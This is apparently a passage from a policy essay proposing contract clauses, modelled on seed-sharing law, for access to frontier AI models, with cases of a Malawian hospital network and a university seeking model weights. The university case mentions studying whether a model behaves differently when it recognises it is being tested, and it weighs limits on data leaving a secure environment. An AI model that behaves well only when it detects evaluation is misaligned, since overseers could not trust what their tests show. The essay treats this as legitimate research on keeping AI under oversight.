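The seed rate would take 7.7% of this developer's profit, unless the developer passed the cost on by raising its prices a little under 1%. A company that earns its money by selling access wouldn't publish its weights to save $77 million, but it might avoid the charge in another way. The seed contract exempts grain sold for food, so a developer with a hosted model could argue that it owes nothing because it keeps the model (the seed) and sells only the answers (the grain). An AI contract would have to state that the charge applies to sales of answers.

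The sequence fund's two rates give the same result because this company's profit is exactly a tenth of its sales. The draft bases the charge on revenue because a developer can easily spend its whole profit on computing power. At $10 million, the charge is too small to change how anybody builds models. It is also much smaller than some voluntary pledges. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge to defenders equals 100 years of these payments.

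A year-round set-aside would turn the $1 billion profit into a $600 million loss, and no company would agree to that. Limiting it to 30 days cuts the cost to about 13% of profit. The company could reduce the cost further by pausing the training of new models for a month and using the training computers for the emergency.

A developer would still be tempted to understate its capacity, by renting computers from a cloud company and saying they weren't its own, or to fill the reserved share with an old, cheap model. The contract should count rented capacity and require the newest model that the User is cleared for. Companies might also build less spare capacity, though 30 days a year is probably too little to affect a decision about a data centre.

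### Making the promises stick

> Clause 9 (enforcement). The Provider, the User and the Board may each enforce this agreement. The Board may inspect records and test models to check that both sides comply.

This adapts FAO's role under the seed contract, but an AI Board would need engineers who could test whether reserved capacity existed. Open-weight licences generally leave enforcement to the developer, which may not want to spend money pursuing a breach that harms only third parties.

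Choosing the Board's members would be hard. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them. By the same reasoning, neither AI companies nor their customers should control the Board. A fixed share of the revenue charge could fund it, so it wouldn't have to ask developers for donations.

> Clause 10 (suspension and appeal). For minor breaches, the Provider warns the User before restricting access. It may suspend access at once if it suspects serious misuse or must obey a government order. It gives reasons within two working days. A panel appointed by the Board hears any appeal within ten working days.

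The seed contract has no suspension clause, because a genebank can't cut off access to seed it has already sent. The warnings come from the African proposal for pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that scientists who are denied genetic data often have no real way to appeal, and they want an independent body to hear such cases.

A contract cannot override a government order, so in a case like the June directive, the draft would require the Provider to give the User a refund and access to the best model the order still allowed. This would be of little help to a User in the middle of a cyberattack, but it would be better than losing access entirely.

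> Clause 11 (disputes). The parties negotiate, then try mediation, then go to binding arbitration under general principles of law. The fund pays the arbitration costs of Users in poorer countries. New terms do not apply to an existing User until it accepts them.

Most of this is taken from seed law with few changes. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, applies Californian law and sends disputes to Californian courts, where few Users in Malawi could afford to litigate. The last sentence comes from the European Commission's draft, under which amending the contract doesn't change existing recipients' rights and duties unless they agree in writing. AI companies would dislike this because they change their terms often, and they would need an exception for urgent security rules.

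The same seed draft would set damages for forbidden uses in proportion to the income earned from them. This works when a company sells something it shouldn't have, but not when a university accidentally leaks a model, because the university earned nothing and the harm could be enormous. No university could pay full compensation either, so an agreement covering model weights has to rely on prevention.

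> Clause 12 (ending). Access lasts 12 months and is renewable. On the last day, the Provider closes every login. A User who holds model weights deletes all copies and proves the deletion to the Board. Clauses 4 and 5 continue to apply.

Under the European Commission's draft, a company could leave the seed system only after ten years, and would then have to stop using the seed. It could keep the seed available for others, offer it back, pass it to another genebank or, as a last resort, destroy it and supply evidence. AI access needs a much shorter term. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically and contracts that require the destruction of data. For model weights, evidence of destruction proves very little, because a User can show the Board an empty disk and still have another copy.

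### A hospital network asks for cyber defence

Suppose a network of 12 hospitals in Malawi wants to check its patient record system for security flaws. It has two IT staff and no professional security certificates. Under clause 1 it gets hosted use, since it doesn't need the weights. A model that can do advanced hacking would probably be in the top risk level, so the network has to show who it is and why it needs the model. Its licence from the health ministry and a video call are enough, and the Provider has to answer within 15 working days.

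If the network uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month, it would pay $1,600 a month, or $19,200 a year, at the November 2026 price of Mythos 5.2. The fund's $10 million would cover about 520 networks of this size for a year if it had no other expenses. The staff can protect patient privacy by scanning the software on a test system with no real records.

The onward transfer rule causes more trouble. Like many small organisations, the network leaves much of its IT work to an outside contractor, and clause 4 forbids sharing a login. The contractor could apply separately, but that could take weeks. A sensible amendment would let the network name two contractor employees and give each a personal login, provided it accepts responsibility for what they do.

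Suppose the model then finds 30 serious flaws. The network didn't write the record system and can't repair it, so it sends the findings to the software company and waits. Clause 4 allows this, but the agreement doesn't require the company to act quickly. The fund might do more good by paying for a third IT worker than for more tokens.

If an attack spreads across hospitals in the region, the Board can declare an emergency and open the reserved capacity. The network benefits only if its staff already know how to use the model, which is a good reason to give it ordinary access first.

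### A university asks for the weights

A university team wants to find out whether a frontier model behaves better when it recognises that someone is testing it. To do this, the team needs to read the model's internal activity while it answers, then alter parts of that activity to see what changes. Hurel and colleagues rate this kind of access as the most dangerous.

Under Carter and Butchello's table, the team would need a specific project to receive a high-risk model in full. It has one, with a grant, a written plan and a head of department who can confirm both. It would still not get the weights under clause 1, because a more contained form of access would be enough. The Provider would run the team's programs in a secure environment, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for dangerous data, and check the results before releasing them.

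The Provider should set a tight limit on outgoing data. A limit of one gigabyte a day is far more than charts and statistics need, and it would let a dishonest team take about 180 gigabytes in six months, or 18% of a one-terabyte model.

The team would still have to trust the Provider, which could delay an embarrassing study or run the programs on a slightly different model from the one it sells. The annex for research projects should therefore give the Provider 30 days to ask the team to remove dangerous details, but no veto over the findings. The Board should be able to confirm which model the team studied, and the Provider should keep that version for two years so that others can repeat the work.

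The case for handing over the weights is stronger if the Provider can't offer a suitable environment, or if the team wants to test the environment itself. An older model might then be enough. If the team needs the newest one, the university signs for it, passes a security inspection and keeps the weights on isolated machines that named staff can use. One university might manage this safely, but if fifty held the weights, each with the 1% yearly chance of a leak assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40%, and the Provider couldn't use clause 12 to get the model back.
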